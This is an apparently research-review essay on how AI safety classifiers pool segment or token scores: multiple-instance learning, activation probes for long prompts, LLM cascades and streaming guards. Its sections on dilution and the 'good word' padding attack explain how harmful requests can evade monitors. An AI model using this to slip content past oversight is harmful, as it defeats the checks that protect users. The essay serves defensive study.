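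### Bags, instances and three assumptions

Multiple-instance learning trains classifiers on groups of items when only the groups are labeled. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez introduced it in 1997 for a problem in drug design, which Sabato and Tishby (2011) describe in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*. A molecule can take several shapes, and it binds to its target if at least one of them fits. An experiment shows whether the molecule binds, but not which shape was responsible. The molecule is called a bag, and its shapes are called instances. For a safety classifier, the bag is a long output and the instances are its segments.

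Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is. If Y is the bag's label and y₁, …, yₙ are the true labels of its instances, each 0 or 1, then

Y = max(y₁, …, yₙ)

This is the OR rule applied to true labels instead of a classifier's guesses. If a report is labeled harmless, all 400 of its sentences are harmless, but a harmful label means only that at least one sentence is harmful. The assumption fits the gas instructions in the chemistry report.

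*Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) defines a threshold assumption, drawing on a review by Foulds and Frank. Under this assumption, a bag is positive if it contains at least tₖ instances of every required kind k. For example, a report might be dangerous only because it lists the ingredients in one chapter and the reaction conditions in another. These are two kinds of instance, each with a threshold of 1.

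Under the collective assumption, every instance contributes to the label. An essay can be manipulative because of a slant that runs through all of it, even if no single sentence is objectionable. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts from the standard assumption, as defined in a survey by Carbonneau and co-authors, but its score is collective. The score adds up an estimated cost for every step a simulated robot takes, then averages the totals over a set of trajectories.

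### Which segments each pooling rule trains

A classifier can learn from whole-text labels by scoring each segment, pooling the scores s₁, …, sₙ into a text score y, and comparing y with the label. The usual loss L is −log y for a harmful text and −log(1 − y) for a harmless one. Training adjusts each segment's score according to the gradient

∂L/∂sᵢ = (∂L/∂y) · (∂y/∂sᵢ)

The first factor is −1/y for a harmful text and 1/(1 − y) for a harmless one under any pooling rule. The second factor depends on the rule and determines how much of the correction each segment receives.

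Suppose that early in training, the classifier gives the harmful chunk of the chemistry report a score of 0.30, a harmless chunk that quotes a wartime threat 0.40, and the other 98 chunks 0.10 each. The last three columns show how each rule divides the upward correction.

| Pooling rule | ∂y/∂sᵢ | Text score y | Harmful chunk | Quoted threat | Other 98 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 for the highest score, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
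| Mean | 1/n | 0.105 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Noisy-OR | (1 − y)/(1 − sᵢ) | 0.99999 | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| Log-sum-exp (r = 10) | exp(r·sᵢ) / Σ exp(r·sⱼ) | 0.12 | 6% | 16% | 78% |
| Attention, with equal weights at first | wᵢ / Σ wⱼ | 0.105 | 1% | 1% | 98% |

With the maximum, training uses only the highest-scoring segment, which here is the quoted threat. This raises the threat's score and makes it more likely to be the highest next time. Harmless texts can correct the mistake if they also contain quoted threats, because training lowers the highest score in each harmless text. If such quotations appear only in harmful reports, nothing corrects it. Even when the highest-scoring segment is harmful, training skips any other harmful segments in the same text.

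Training with the mean raises every chunk's score by the same amount, so it has much the same fault as copying the labels. It also penalises correct answers. If the classifier scored the harmful chunk at 1 and every other chunk at 0, y would be 0.01 and the loss would be 4.6, whereas scoring every chunk in every text at 0.5 would give a loss of only 0.69. The correct answer would still have a loss of 2.3 when averaged with an equal number of perfectly scored harmless reports.

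Noisy-OR treats the scores as independent probabilities and computes the chance that at least one segment is harmful:

y = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

This is the formula for false alarms under the OR rule, with a separate probability for each segment. In the example, many low scores already combine to near certainty, so the total correction is about 6,000 times smaller than with the mean. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) found the same problem in speech recognition. The system gave one speech sound a probability of about 0.02 in each of 130 short frames, which noisy-OR turned into 0.93 for the whole recording. With that probability already so high, training did little to teach the system where the sound occurred. Noisy-OR also penalises false alarms too heavily, because a single mistake usually spans several neighbouring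 frames and each one is penalised.

Log-sum-exp is a smooth compromise between the mean and the maximum:

y = (1/r) · log[(exp(r·s₁) + … + exp(r·sₙ)) / n]

It approaches the mean as r approaches zero and the maximum as r grows, as *A deep multiple instance learning approach based on coarse labels* (2025) notes in a study of land-cover maps. With r = 10, the harmful chunk gets six times as much of the correction as it does with the mean. Raising r to 20 increases the harmful chunk's share to 10%, but it also increases the quoted threat's share to 73%. A larger r concentrates training on whichever segment currently scores highest, whether or not that segment is harmful.

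Attention pooling learns the weights instead. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, represent each instance by a vector hₖ and give it the weight

aₖ = exp(w·tanh(V hₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(w·tanh(V hⱼ))

where training sets the vector w and the matrix V. A classifier then reads the weighted average of the vectors. In the gated version, the network multiplies each entry of tanh(V hₖ) by the matching entry of a second learned function, sigmoid(U hₖ), before applying w. This lets it represent more complicated relations.

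In a simpler version that averages scores rather than vectors, the gradient of the weighted average y with respect to a segment's weight wᵢ is (sᵢ − y) / Σ wⱼ, where sᵢ is the segment's score. Training therefore moves weight towards segments that score above the average in a harmful text, as intended, but towards the lowest-scoring segments in a harmless one. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, point out that the classifier can then get a harmless recording right while still giving high scores to parts of it that carry little weight.

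### Evidence from sound recordings

That second paper by Wang and colleagues tests how much these faults matter in practice. They trained a network on about 50,000 ten-second clips from YouTube, with labels that named the vehicle and warning sounds in each clip but not when they occurred. The 488 test clips had labels for both, so the network had to name the sounds and also find when they occurred.

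One of their five rules, linear softmax, uses each score as its own weight, so that y = Σ sᵢ² / Σ sᵢ. In a positive recording, training raises scores above y/2 and lowers those below, so it separates segments only once one of them stands out. With the scores used earlier for the finished chemistry report, 0.95 for the harmful chunk and 0.05 for the other 99, y/2 is 0.097, so training would raise the harmful chunk's score and lower the rest. In the early-training example above, however, y/2 is 0.059, and all 100 scores would rise.

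The table gives results in percent. The error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra sounds divided by the number of true sounds, so it can exceed 100%.

| Pooling rule | F1, whole clips | Precision, single seconds | Recall, single seconds | F1, single seconds | Error rate, single seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 45.3 | 49.0 | 27.7 | 35.4 | 84.7 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 41.3 | 105.9 |
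| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 45.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 84.3 |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5 | 38.2 | 48.6 | 42.8 | 100.6 |
| Attention | 49.2 | 36.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 | 102.5 |

The errors match the gradients. The maximum found few of the seconds that contained a sound, while the mean and attention marked many seconds that contained none. On whole clips, the last four rules were within 1.5 points of each other, so an engineer who looked only at the whole-clip results could easily have chosen the mean, which had the highest error rate on single seconds.

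When Wang and colleagues trained a larger network on two million clips, the maximum's F1 on single seconds rose to 42.2, and the other four rules scored between 45.4 and 46.8. The mean had the highest F1, but its error rate was 101.8%, compared with 78.9% for linear softmax. More data and a larger network reduced the differences between the rules but did not remove them. *Power pooling* (2020) builds on this work with a rule that adapts to each kind of sound.

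These sounds are much easier to find than a short harmful passage. The counts in the first experiment imply that a sound filled about seven of a clip's ten seconds on average, so the mean raised most of the scores correctly. In the chemistry report, it would correctly raise the score of only one chunk in 100.

Comparing the maximum with noisy-OR shows an even wider gap between the two tasks. On whole clips, the maximum had an F1 score of 50.1 and noisy-OR had 49.6. In the speech experiment, the systems learned only which sounds each utterance contained. When they had to transcribe the sounds in order, the maximum got 41% of them wrong and noisy-OR got 92% wrong.

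### How many labelled texts are needed

Sabato and Tishby restate a theorem that Blum and Kalai proved in 1998 for bags whose instances are independent draws from one distribution. If an efficient algorithm can learn a family of classifiers despite random one-sided label errors, then an efficient algorithm can also learn that family from bags. This justifies giving each sentence its text's label when the sentences are independent. But sentences in a report share a subject, so a classifier trained this way can learn to treat the subject itself, such as chemistry, as a sign of harm.

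Sabato and Tishby drop the independence assumption and ask how the amount of training data needed grows with the size of the bags. They measure this by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A higher VC dimension means that more training examples may be needed in the worst case. If the family has VC dimension d on single segments, its VC dimension on texts of up to r segments is at most

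max(16, 2d·log₂(2e·r))

where e is about 2.718. For 100 chunks, the bound is about 18d. For 10,000 tokens it is about 31d, so 100 times as many segments raise the bound by only 73% if d stays the same. The result holds for any known rule that turns the labels of the segments into the label of the text, including a threshold rule. For linear classifiers and the OR rule, Sabato and Tishby also prove a lower bound that grows with the logarithm of r, so some growth is unavoidable.

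Even when learning a classifier takes little data, it may take a lot of computation. An earlier result they cite shows that no algorithm for learning box-shaped classifiers can be efficient in both bag size and the number of features, unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory is true. They also give an algorithm that turns any efficient learner that tolerates one-sided errors into a learner for bags, with a running time that grows polynomially with bag size.

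These guarantees all concern labels for whole texts. Sabato and Tishby give a simple example in which segment labels are impossible to learn. Every bag contains one positive and one negative instance, so every bag is positive and the bag labels don't distinguish the two kinds of instance. Something similar could happen with safety data. Suppose every harmful report in the training set contains both dangerous instructions and the sentence "for educational purposes only", and no harmless report contains either. A classifier could then label every training text correctly by flagging only the disclaimer. It would also label test texts from the same source correctly, but it would miss dangerous instructions that come without the disclaimer.

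Whole-text accuracy is also a weak test of localisation when the classifier has learned to recognise harmful content. If it flags only one of the four harmful sentences in each report, its recall is 100% on texts but 25% on sentences. Ilse and colleagues saw a similar pattern in images of colon tissue, where a classifier that scored patches separately picked out only a few of the relevant ones. Their attention pooling reached an AUROC of 0.968 on whole images, compared with 0.914 for taking the maximum patch score and 0.866 for taking the mean. In an example image, the patches with the highest attention weights largely matched the relevant ones, but the paper reports no localisation score across the dataset.

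### Classifiers that learn from what is missing

A classifier can also label texts correctly by detecting that something harmless is absent. Raff and Holt designed a test for this, using artificial bags of 16-number vectors. Each positive bag contained one to four positive instances among random background ones. In training, every negative bag also contained an easily recognised harmless marker, which they moved to the positive bags for the final test. A model that follows the standard assumption ignores the marker, because a harmless instance can't make a bag negative.

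Four of the five popular neural designs that Raff and Holt tested, including the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues, had an AUROC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in the test. These four had learned to call a bag positive when the marker was missing, so they ranked every positive test bag below every negative one. Raff and Holt also count the fifth design as a failure, but it never learned the training data, so its result is weak evidence about the assumption. An older network that takes the maximum of the instance scores passed with an AUROC of 1.000. A method that copies bag labels to instances also passed, with 0.998, perhaps because the background instances in this test really are independent.

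In a safety classifier, the marker might be a refusal or a reminder to consult a professional. A classifier that treats such sentences as evidence of safety would be vulnerable to what Raff and Holt call a "good word" attack, in which someone adds innocuous content to evade detection. Taking the maximum score prevents this if the classifier scores each segment separately, since an extra segment can't lower the maximum. It offers less protection with token scores from a language model, because text placed before the harmful span can change the scores of the tokens in that span.

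The network that takes the maximum had an AUROC of 0.000 in a test where a bag was positive only if it contained two kinds of instance. It could handle the gas instructions, but it would be a poor choice for the report that is dangerous only because it contains both the ingredients and the reaction conditions.

### A multiple-instance guard for model outputs

*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) applies these ideas to models that answer questions about images. Its guard, OutGuard, treats a reply as a bag and the model's activations at each output token as the instances. At every layer, a classifier uses gated attention to compute a weighted average of the activations, then classifies the reply from that average. OutGuard keeps only the layers that do well on validation data, 18 of them for LLaVA 1.6, and takes a majority vote among their classifiers.

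Training uses three losses. The first compares the verdict with the label of the whole reply. The second pushes the attention to concentrate on a few tokens. The third makes the activations of the most-attended tokens similar to each other and different from the rest. When Li and Zhan removed the gate, the second loss or the third loss, no layer met the standard for selection, so the method appears to depend on each of these parts.

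Five language models supplied the labels by majority vote. The main dataset has 2,694 image-question pairs, half of which led to harmful replies. Li and Zhan trained and tested separate guards for LLaVA and Qwen 3.5.

| Test | LLaVA: harmful replies missed | LLaVA: false alarms | Qwen: harmful replies missed | Qwen: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the same datasets | 5.5% | 7.5% | 1.2% | 6.3% |
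| Two other datasets | 2.1% | 20.8% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous | – | 58.4% | – | 63.2% |

OutGuard's false-alarm rates, in the last row, are the lowest of any guard in the comparison, but it still blocked more than half of these exchanges. Most of its advantage on the held-out pairs seems to come from the labels. In its original form, which judges inputs, the rival guard LoD had an AUROC of 0.616 on LLaVA. Li and Zhan retrained LoD's classifier with their labels for outputs, which raised its AUROC to 0.947, compared with 0.973 for OutGuard. On Qwen, retraining raised LoD's AUROC from 0.537 to 0.903, and OutGuard reached 0.994, so the new design added more there.

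Li and Zhan assume that a reply is harmful when a "sufficient number of instances" carry harmful signals. This threshold assumption makes sense for tokens, since one token is rarely harmful by itself. But they don't specify the number, and a weighted average can't measure how many tokens carry harmful signals, because it would stay the same if every token appeared twice with the same activations.

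The average can also be diluted in the same way as attention inside a guard model, because the gate limits how far any token's attention score can rise above the others. The third loss may make this worse for short passages, because in the best setting it treats the top 30% of tokens as important, while only about 1% of the tokens in the chemistry report are harmful.

The training data might also encourage the shortcut that Raff and Holt found. Of the 1,347 harmless replies in the main dataset, 847 are refusals or warnings, so a classifier could do well by learning that a reply without a warning is harmful. Li and Zhan test only verdicts on whole replies, so their results can't show whether the guard attends to the harmful tokens.

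### What span labels add

The alternative is to have people mark the harmful passages. *REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) did this for 6,011 prompts, about half of them unsafe. Annotators marked harmful actions and their targets, as well as harmless phrases that look dangerous, such as "kill the lights". The prompts are short user inputs rather than long outputs, so the results don't measure dilution. FineHarm, a dataset for classifiers that judge text as it is written, has token labels for model responses.

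Piano and colleagues then trained each of three models in three ways: with whole-prompt labels only, with harmful spans added, and with both harmful and harmless spans added. Adding both kinds of span changed F1 by at most four points on four ordinary test sets, and did not always raise it. It reduced false alarms in all three models on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model | Whole-prompt labels only | Harmful spans added | Harmful and harmless spans added |
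|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32% | 27% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 31% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 36% | 18% |

The harmless spans account for most of the improvement in Llama and all of it in Gemma. The size of Gemma's gain is uncertain because the same paper's main results list the fully trained model's false-alarm rate as 25%, not 18%. Still, the pattern suggests that annotators should also mark passages that might fool a classifier, such as the quoted threat in the chemistry report.

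Span labels also make it possible to measure localisation. Llama 3.3 70B, given only a few examples of the task, had an F1 of 0.92 when classifying REMEDy prompts but 0.64 when finding the marked spans, even though an overlap of half counted as a match. The trained Gemma model scored 0.98 and 0.84. Some of Llama's shortfall may be because a few examples were not enough to show how the annotators chose span boundaries.

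Marking spans takes work. Piano and colleagues annotated the first 1,000 prompts by hand, then had a language model draft the other annotations and people review each one. For long outputs, though, marking spans may add little time. An 8,000-word report takes 32 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, whichever kind of label the annotator gives. An annotator who judges the report harmful because of one passage has already found that passage, and a harmless report has no harmful spans to mark. Marking all the harmless passages that look dangerous would take longer.

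A developer who trains on whole-text labels can still use a small set of span labels for testing. With 300 reports in which the harmful span is marked, the developer could estimate, to within about six percentage points, how often the highest-scoring chunk overlaps that span.

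## How do averaging, maximum and rolling windows compare on real long inputs?

When a harmful request is a tiny part of a very long prompt, averaging token scores misses nearly every attack. Taking the maximum token score catches the attacks but can flag many harmless prompts. Averaging scores within short windows and then taking the highest average comes closest to avoiding both problems. When signs of harm are spread throughout a text, averaging all the scores does at least as well as taking the maximum. Nearly all of this evidence comes from user prompts rather than model outputs.

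### Requests hidden in a million tokens of code

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most demanding test. They trained probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The training data was mostly short and consisted of 1,928 attack prompts, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 conversations that turn malicious over several turns.

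The harmless long test prompts were coding requests from real users, surrounded by enough public code to bring each prompt close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks had a similar structure, with a harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last code repository. A 100-token request would make up about 0.01% of such a prompt, roughly a hundredth of the harmful share in the chemistry report.

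### How each probe combines its token scores

The linear mean probe averages its token scores. The exponential moving average (EMA) probe, which researchers at Anthropic proposed in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), starts from the same trained probe. At test time it keeps a running average of the token scores sⱼ and takes the highest value the average reaches:

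EMAⱼ = 0.5·sⱼ + 0.5·EMAⱼ₋₁

The EMA probe gives each token half the weight of the one after it. For independent noise, this smooths about as much as averaging three tokens, so the probe is close to a plain maximum.

The other probes first pass each token's activations through a small neural network, which produces a vector yⱼ. An attention probe has several heads, each with a value vector v that scores tokens and a query vector q that weights them. One head's output is

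Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)·(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

Kramár and colleagues introduced MultiMax, which drops the attention weights and adds up each head's highest token score, the largest value of v·yⱼ. Their rolling attention probe keeps the weights but applies the attention formula separately to each window of 10 tokens, then takes the highest window score. The weights add up to 1 within each window, so text outside it can't dilute them.

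### Results on the long prompts

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short validation prompts by minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts 50, a missed attack 5 and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. They also report results with a weight of 1 for missed attacks, which leads to higher thresholds.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Missed, stricter threshold | Flagged, stricter threshold |
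|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Linear EMA | 1.7% | 13.6% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 0.9% | 23.4% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Rolling attention in training, MultiMax in use | 1.7% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

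The miss rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks. At that size, 0.4% is one attack and 3.0% is seven, so small differences in those columns mean little.

The linear mean probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and almost all long ones, as dilution would predict. The attention probe missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. Kramár and colleagues say it raises too many false alarms on long prompts, but their results show no false alarms and many misses. Softmax dilution explains these misses well. In the earlier worked example, 80 harmful tokens with a 5-point lead kept 27% of the attention in a text of 32,000 tokens. At 900,000 tokens they would keep 1.3%. Veličković and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained an attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head's attention was sharply focused at that size but spread out as the sets grew.

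Replacing attention with a maximum after training removes the dilution but creates another problem. During training, a harmless token can have a high value score with little effect on the probe's output if its attention weight is low. MultiMax ignores the weights, so that token can determine the result. McKenzie and colleagues give an example of scores and weights diverging in their own attention probe. The word "jammer" scored as high-stakes, but the probe put most of its attention on "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. A maximum over the value scores would have picked "jammer". Harmless words with high scores and low weights probably contribute to the 44% false-alarm rate of the probe that was trained with attention and switched to MultiMax afterwards.

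Much of that 44% false-alarm rate also comes from the threshold, which was fitted to short prompts and is too low for the highest of 900,000 scores. With the stricter threshold, the rate fell to 3.8% and the probe still caught 98% of the long attacks. The two sets of results may come from different training runs of the probe, because Kramár and colleagues also chose the run by validation error. Even so, the difference between the maximum and the rolling window is smaller than it appears in the first two columns.

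The probes in the last two rows were both trained with windows, but at test time one kept the windows and the other took the plain maximum. At the stricter threshold, the probe using the maximum missed about half as many attacks, with almost the same false-alarm rate. Training with windows may therefore matter more than using them at test time, perhaps because the probe learns not to give isolated harmless tokens high scores.

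Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The search found the maximum method without being given it. An early design was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The final design, which used both the highest and lowest scores in the text, missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. These figures are less independent than the others because the search used some long prompts to rank its candidates.

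### Why no rule wins every test

The best probe varies across the study's nine test sets. The table shows four of them. The harmless conversations discuss security without turning malicious, and the disguised attacks are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
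|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mean | 13.7% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.3% |
| Linear EMA | 11.4% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 75.4% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 3.3% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.4% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 70.5% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 11.5% |

A long attack contains one explicit request, so a single high score can reveal it. In a multi-turn attack, the intent emerges gradually, and a harmless conversation about security uses much of the same vocabulary. The two probes that catch nearly all multi-turn attacks also flag most of the harmless conversations, so they may be flagging any discussion of hacking. Each probe uses one threshold for all nine sets, and some of the differences would shrink at equal false-alarm rates.

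The overall ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. The published overall error is 6.2% for the linear mean and 8.6% for EMA, so the linear mean ranks better even though it misses almost every long attack. These figures match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, although the paper states a weight of 5. With a weight of 5, the overall error would be 12.3% for the linear mean and 8.5% for EMA.

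A probe's error also depends on the seed, the number that sets its random starting parameters. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. Compared with using a typical seed, this lowered the overall test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the choice of design made a difference of about 4 points. The ranking of the best designs is uncertain. When they resampled the seeds, rolling attention beat the AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time.

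The best of the 100 attention probes had an overall test error of 1.8%, lower than the best rolling attention probe at 2.2%. Missing 88% of the long attacks would alone account for 1.5 points of error, so this probe almost certainly missed far fewer. The probe selected on the validation set was a different one, with an error of 3.5%. Some attention probes evidently handle long prompts after training on short ones, but validation on short prompts can't identify them. Adding even a few long prompts to the validation set might help, and would take much less computation than training on them.

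### Training on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues also trained one attention probe on long prompts. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, so attention pooling can work at this length. To keep half its attention on 80 tokens out of 900,000, a head must score them 9.3 points higher than the rest. Training rewards a gap that large only when the prompts are long.

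Training on long prompts took 22 times as much computation because the activations for million-token prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory. Rolling attention performed nearly as well without long training data, missing 3.0% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. The gap is only about four attacks, and the two probes may not have been tested on the same prompts, since the long-trained probe's rates don't fit the same test-set sizes. The rolling window seems the better choice for a developer who wants to retrain probes often. Long training data would be much easier to handle for texts of 10,000 tokens.

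### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A language model that reads the whole prompt can also miss long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 6.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.4%, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4%. All three had false-alarm rates below 1% on long harmless prompts. Over all nine test sets, Flash had an error rate of 2.0%, lower than that of any probe chosen by validation error, but it costs more than 10,000 times as much to run as a probe.

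Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe and the language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and the language model classifies the rest. To set the thresholds, they started with the language model classifying every prompt. They then moved prompts to the probe in stages, from either the bottom or the top of the score range, each time choosing the end that added less error per language model call saved.

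The cascade with the lowest error sent about 8% of prompts to Flash (an appendix says 3%) and outperformed both the probe and Flash alone. A cascade could also match Flash's error at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. These gains are uncertain because most of the error bars overlap and Kramár and colleagues used test results to pick the best cascade. They don't report its error on long prompts separately. If a long attack's probe score falls between the thresholds, the verdict depends on a language model that may overlook the attack, so the choice of model matters more for long texts. With Flash Lite, the cascade could let through many attacks that the probe had scored as suspicious.

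McKenzie and colleagues used a simpler cascade for high-stakes conversations. They sent the conversations with probe scores nearest the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. This usually beat either one alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. The main exception was Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest language model, which did best alone.

### When the whole conversation matters

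In the same study, McKenzie and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about pooling. They compared six rules: the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, the maximum of a 40-token rolling mean, a softmax-weighted mean and attention. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts of roughly 20 to 200 words and tested them on outside datasets with texts of up to 4,000 tokens.

Attention, the softmax-weighted mean and the plain mean performed best, with similar results, and the last token performed worst. The maximum and the rolling maximum came close to the best methods only on a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of it, whereas specific words may determine the stakes in the medical set.

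Their hand-written examples show the weaknesses of both approaches. The attention probe rated a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" with a food delivery as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". A maximum would be at least as vulnerable to such words. But dilution could also lower the probe's score within a single sentence when a harmful request followed a harmless one, as in a request for a Barcelona itinerary and then instructions for harassing people in the street.

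Using only the last token sometimes works well. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested pooling rules on texts of no more than 512 tokens, using a probe based on the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The last token gave an AUROC of 0.952, the maximum 0.885 and the mean 0.853. Averaging over the response alone raised the mean's AUROC to 0.932, so including the prompt caused most of the gap between the mean and the last token. Operators who average scores should probably exclude the prompt's tokens from the average, though the model still needs them as input.

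### Harm throughout a natural prompt

Ronchetti's content-moderation tests used long prompts from a public safety dataset instead of requests inserted into filler. The guard tested, kNNGuard, needs no training. It compares a prompt's activations with those of 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples, then decides by a vote among the 13 closest. The original version uses only the activations at the prompt's last token.

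On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, this version had an average AUROC of 0.554 across two models, hardly better than chance, compared with 0.742 on short prompts. Replacing the short examples with longer ones raised the long-prompt average to 0.722. The gain came from the length of the examples, not from pooling. Last-token activations change with the length of the text, so a long harmless prompt and a short harmless example can have very different activations.

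Ronchetti then scored the activations at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores, which raised the AUROC to 0.828. Taking the maximum instead gave 0.815. That is a small difference when the 95% confidence interval around 0.828 runs from 0.790 to 0.861, and it doesn't establish that averaging two scores is better. The improvement over the last token alone is much clearer. (The same change made the guard worse at checking answers against documents.)

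Ronchetti attributes the improvement to less dilution, but other results in the paper make that doubtful. A separate text-embedding model detected the harm about equally well from the first, middle or last 256 tokens of these prompts, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.88. When a newer embedding model processed each prompt in overlapping chunks instead of all at once, its AUROC rose only from 0.847 to 0.853. If harmless text had been diluting a short harmful passage, chunking should have helped more. Scoring several positions may have helped mainly because it gave the guard several chances to produce a usable score.

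The original embedding model, which reads only the first 256 tokens, did best on these long prompts, with an AUROC of 0.894 once it had longer examples for comparison. On Gemini's long prompts, reading only the first 256 tokens would miss every attack placed after the code. A benchmark of naturally harmful prompts can therefore favour a classifier that ignores most of the text, so it needs to be paired with a benchmark where the harmful text is short and could be anywhere.

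### From prompts to outputs

The mean should also fail on model outputs when the harmful share is small enough, because pooling works the same way whoever wrote the text. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) provides some direct evidence, although for false statements rather than harmful ones. It trained detectors on the activations of models writing long factual answers, and the maximum beat the mean for all three models at both length limits. For Mistral-Nemo, the lead grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points when average answer length rose from 237 to 922 tokens, and for a 70-billion-parameter model it grew from 2.8 to 4.6 points. For an 8-billion-parameter model, whose answers only doubled in length, it stayed at about one point.

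The failure of attention pooling may apply less to ordinary reports. At the length of the chemistry report, the harmful tokens in the worked example would still get about half the attention. This is consistent with the good results McKenzie and colleagues got with attention pooling on texts of up to 4,000 tokens. An attention probe trained on short texts could be adequate for ordinary reports but still fail on the longest agent records.

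False alarm rates are the least certain part of this comparison. Gemini's filler was computer code, which seldom resembles a request for help with an attack. In a report on chemical weapons, the harmless text resembles the harmful passage much more closely, so a maximum would probably flag such reports more often. Cunningham and colleagues use smoothed token scores on real model replies, but they don't compare pooling rules at different lengths. Kramár and colleagues list probes for outputs as future work.

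### Where the raised-interval model fits

The raised-interval model, which treats a harmful span as a run of raised scores in independent noise, correctly predicts the largest effect. Under the model, detecting a 100-token request in 900,000 tokens with 90% recall and 1% false alarms requires harmful tokens to score 34 standard deviations above harmless ones when using the mean, 3.6 when using the largest single score, and 1.5 when using the best 10-token window. In line with this, the linear mean probe failed, while the probes that used maxima or windows found the requests. The model also predicts that a maximum needs a higher threshold in a longer text.

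This also fits the high-stakes results. If the signal is spread across the whole conversation, the matching window is the whole text, and the mean should beat the maximum. The natural prompts in Ronchetti's tests would be a good test of this, but the paper doesn't report the mean over all positions.

In Gemini's results, plain maxima did about as well as rolling windows after training with windows, so the predicted advantage of a 10-token window over a single token did not appear. Correlation between neighbouring scores could explain this. At the correlation of 0.8 used earlier, averaging ten scores strengthens the signal by a factor of 1.4, compared with 3.2 for independent scores.

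False alarms also increased far less with prompt length than they would if errors were independent. The rolling attention probe flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts. Even if those prompts averaged 10,000 tokens, a 900,000-token prompt would have 90 times as many chances for a false alarm, and independent errors would raise the rate to 47%. The actual rate was 1.2%, presumably because the added code almost never scored high.

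The model also treats the token scores as fixed, but they depend partly on the pooling rule used in training. The same maximum rule flagged 44% of long harmless prompts after training with ordinary attention and 1.8% after training with 10-token windows.

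## Can a text be judged while it is still being written?

The pooling rules compared so far all work on finished text. Chatbots usually show a reply while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waits for the last word either delays the reply or acts after the user has read the harmful passage. A streaming classifier scores the reply after every token, using only the prompt and the text so far, and stops the model if the score gets too high. On replies of a few hundred words, the best streaming classifiers are about as accurate as classifiers that read the whole reply, but there is much less evidence on longer outputs.

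### A stop that nobody can reverse

*FreoStream* (2026) defines a streaming guard as a function that returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block) at each token. The first unsafe token ends the reply. If sₜ is the score for the first t tokens, the decision depends on the running maximum

Mₜ = max(Mₜ₋₁, sₜ)

and the reply stops once Mₜ reaches the threshold. A human reader can forgive an alarming paragraph when the next page turns out to condemn it, but the running maximum never falls. Streaming therefore applies the OR rule to every opening stretch of the text, and each new token is another chance of a false alarm.

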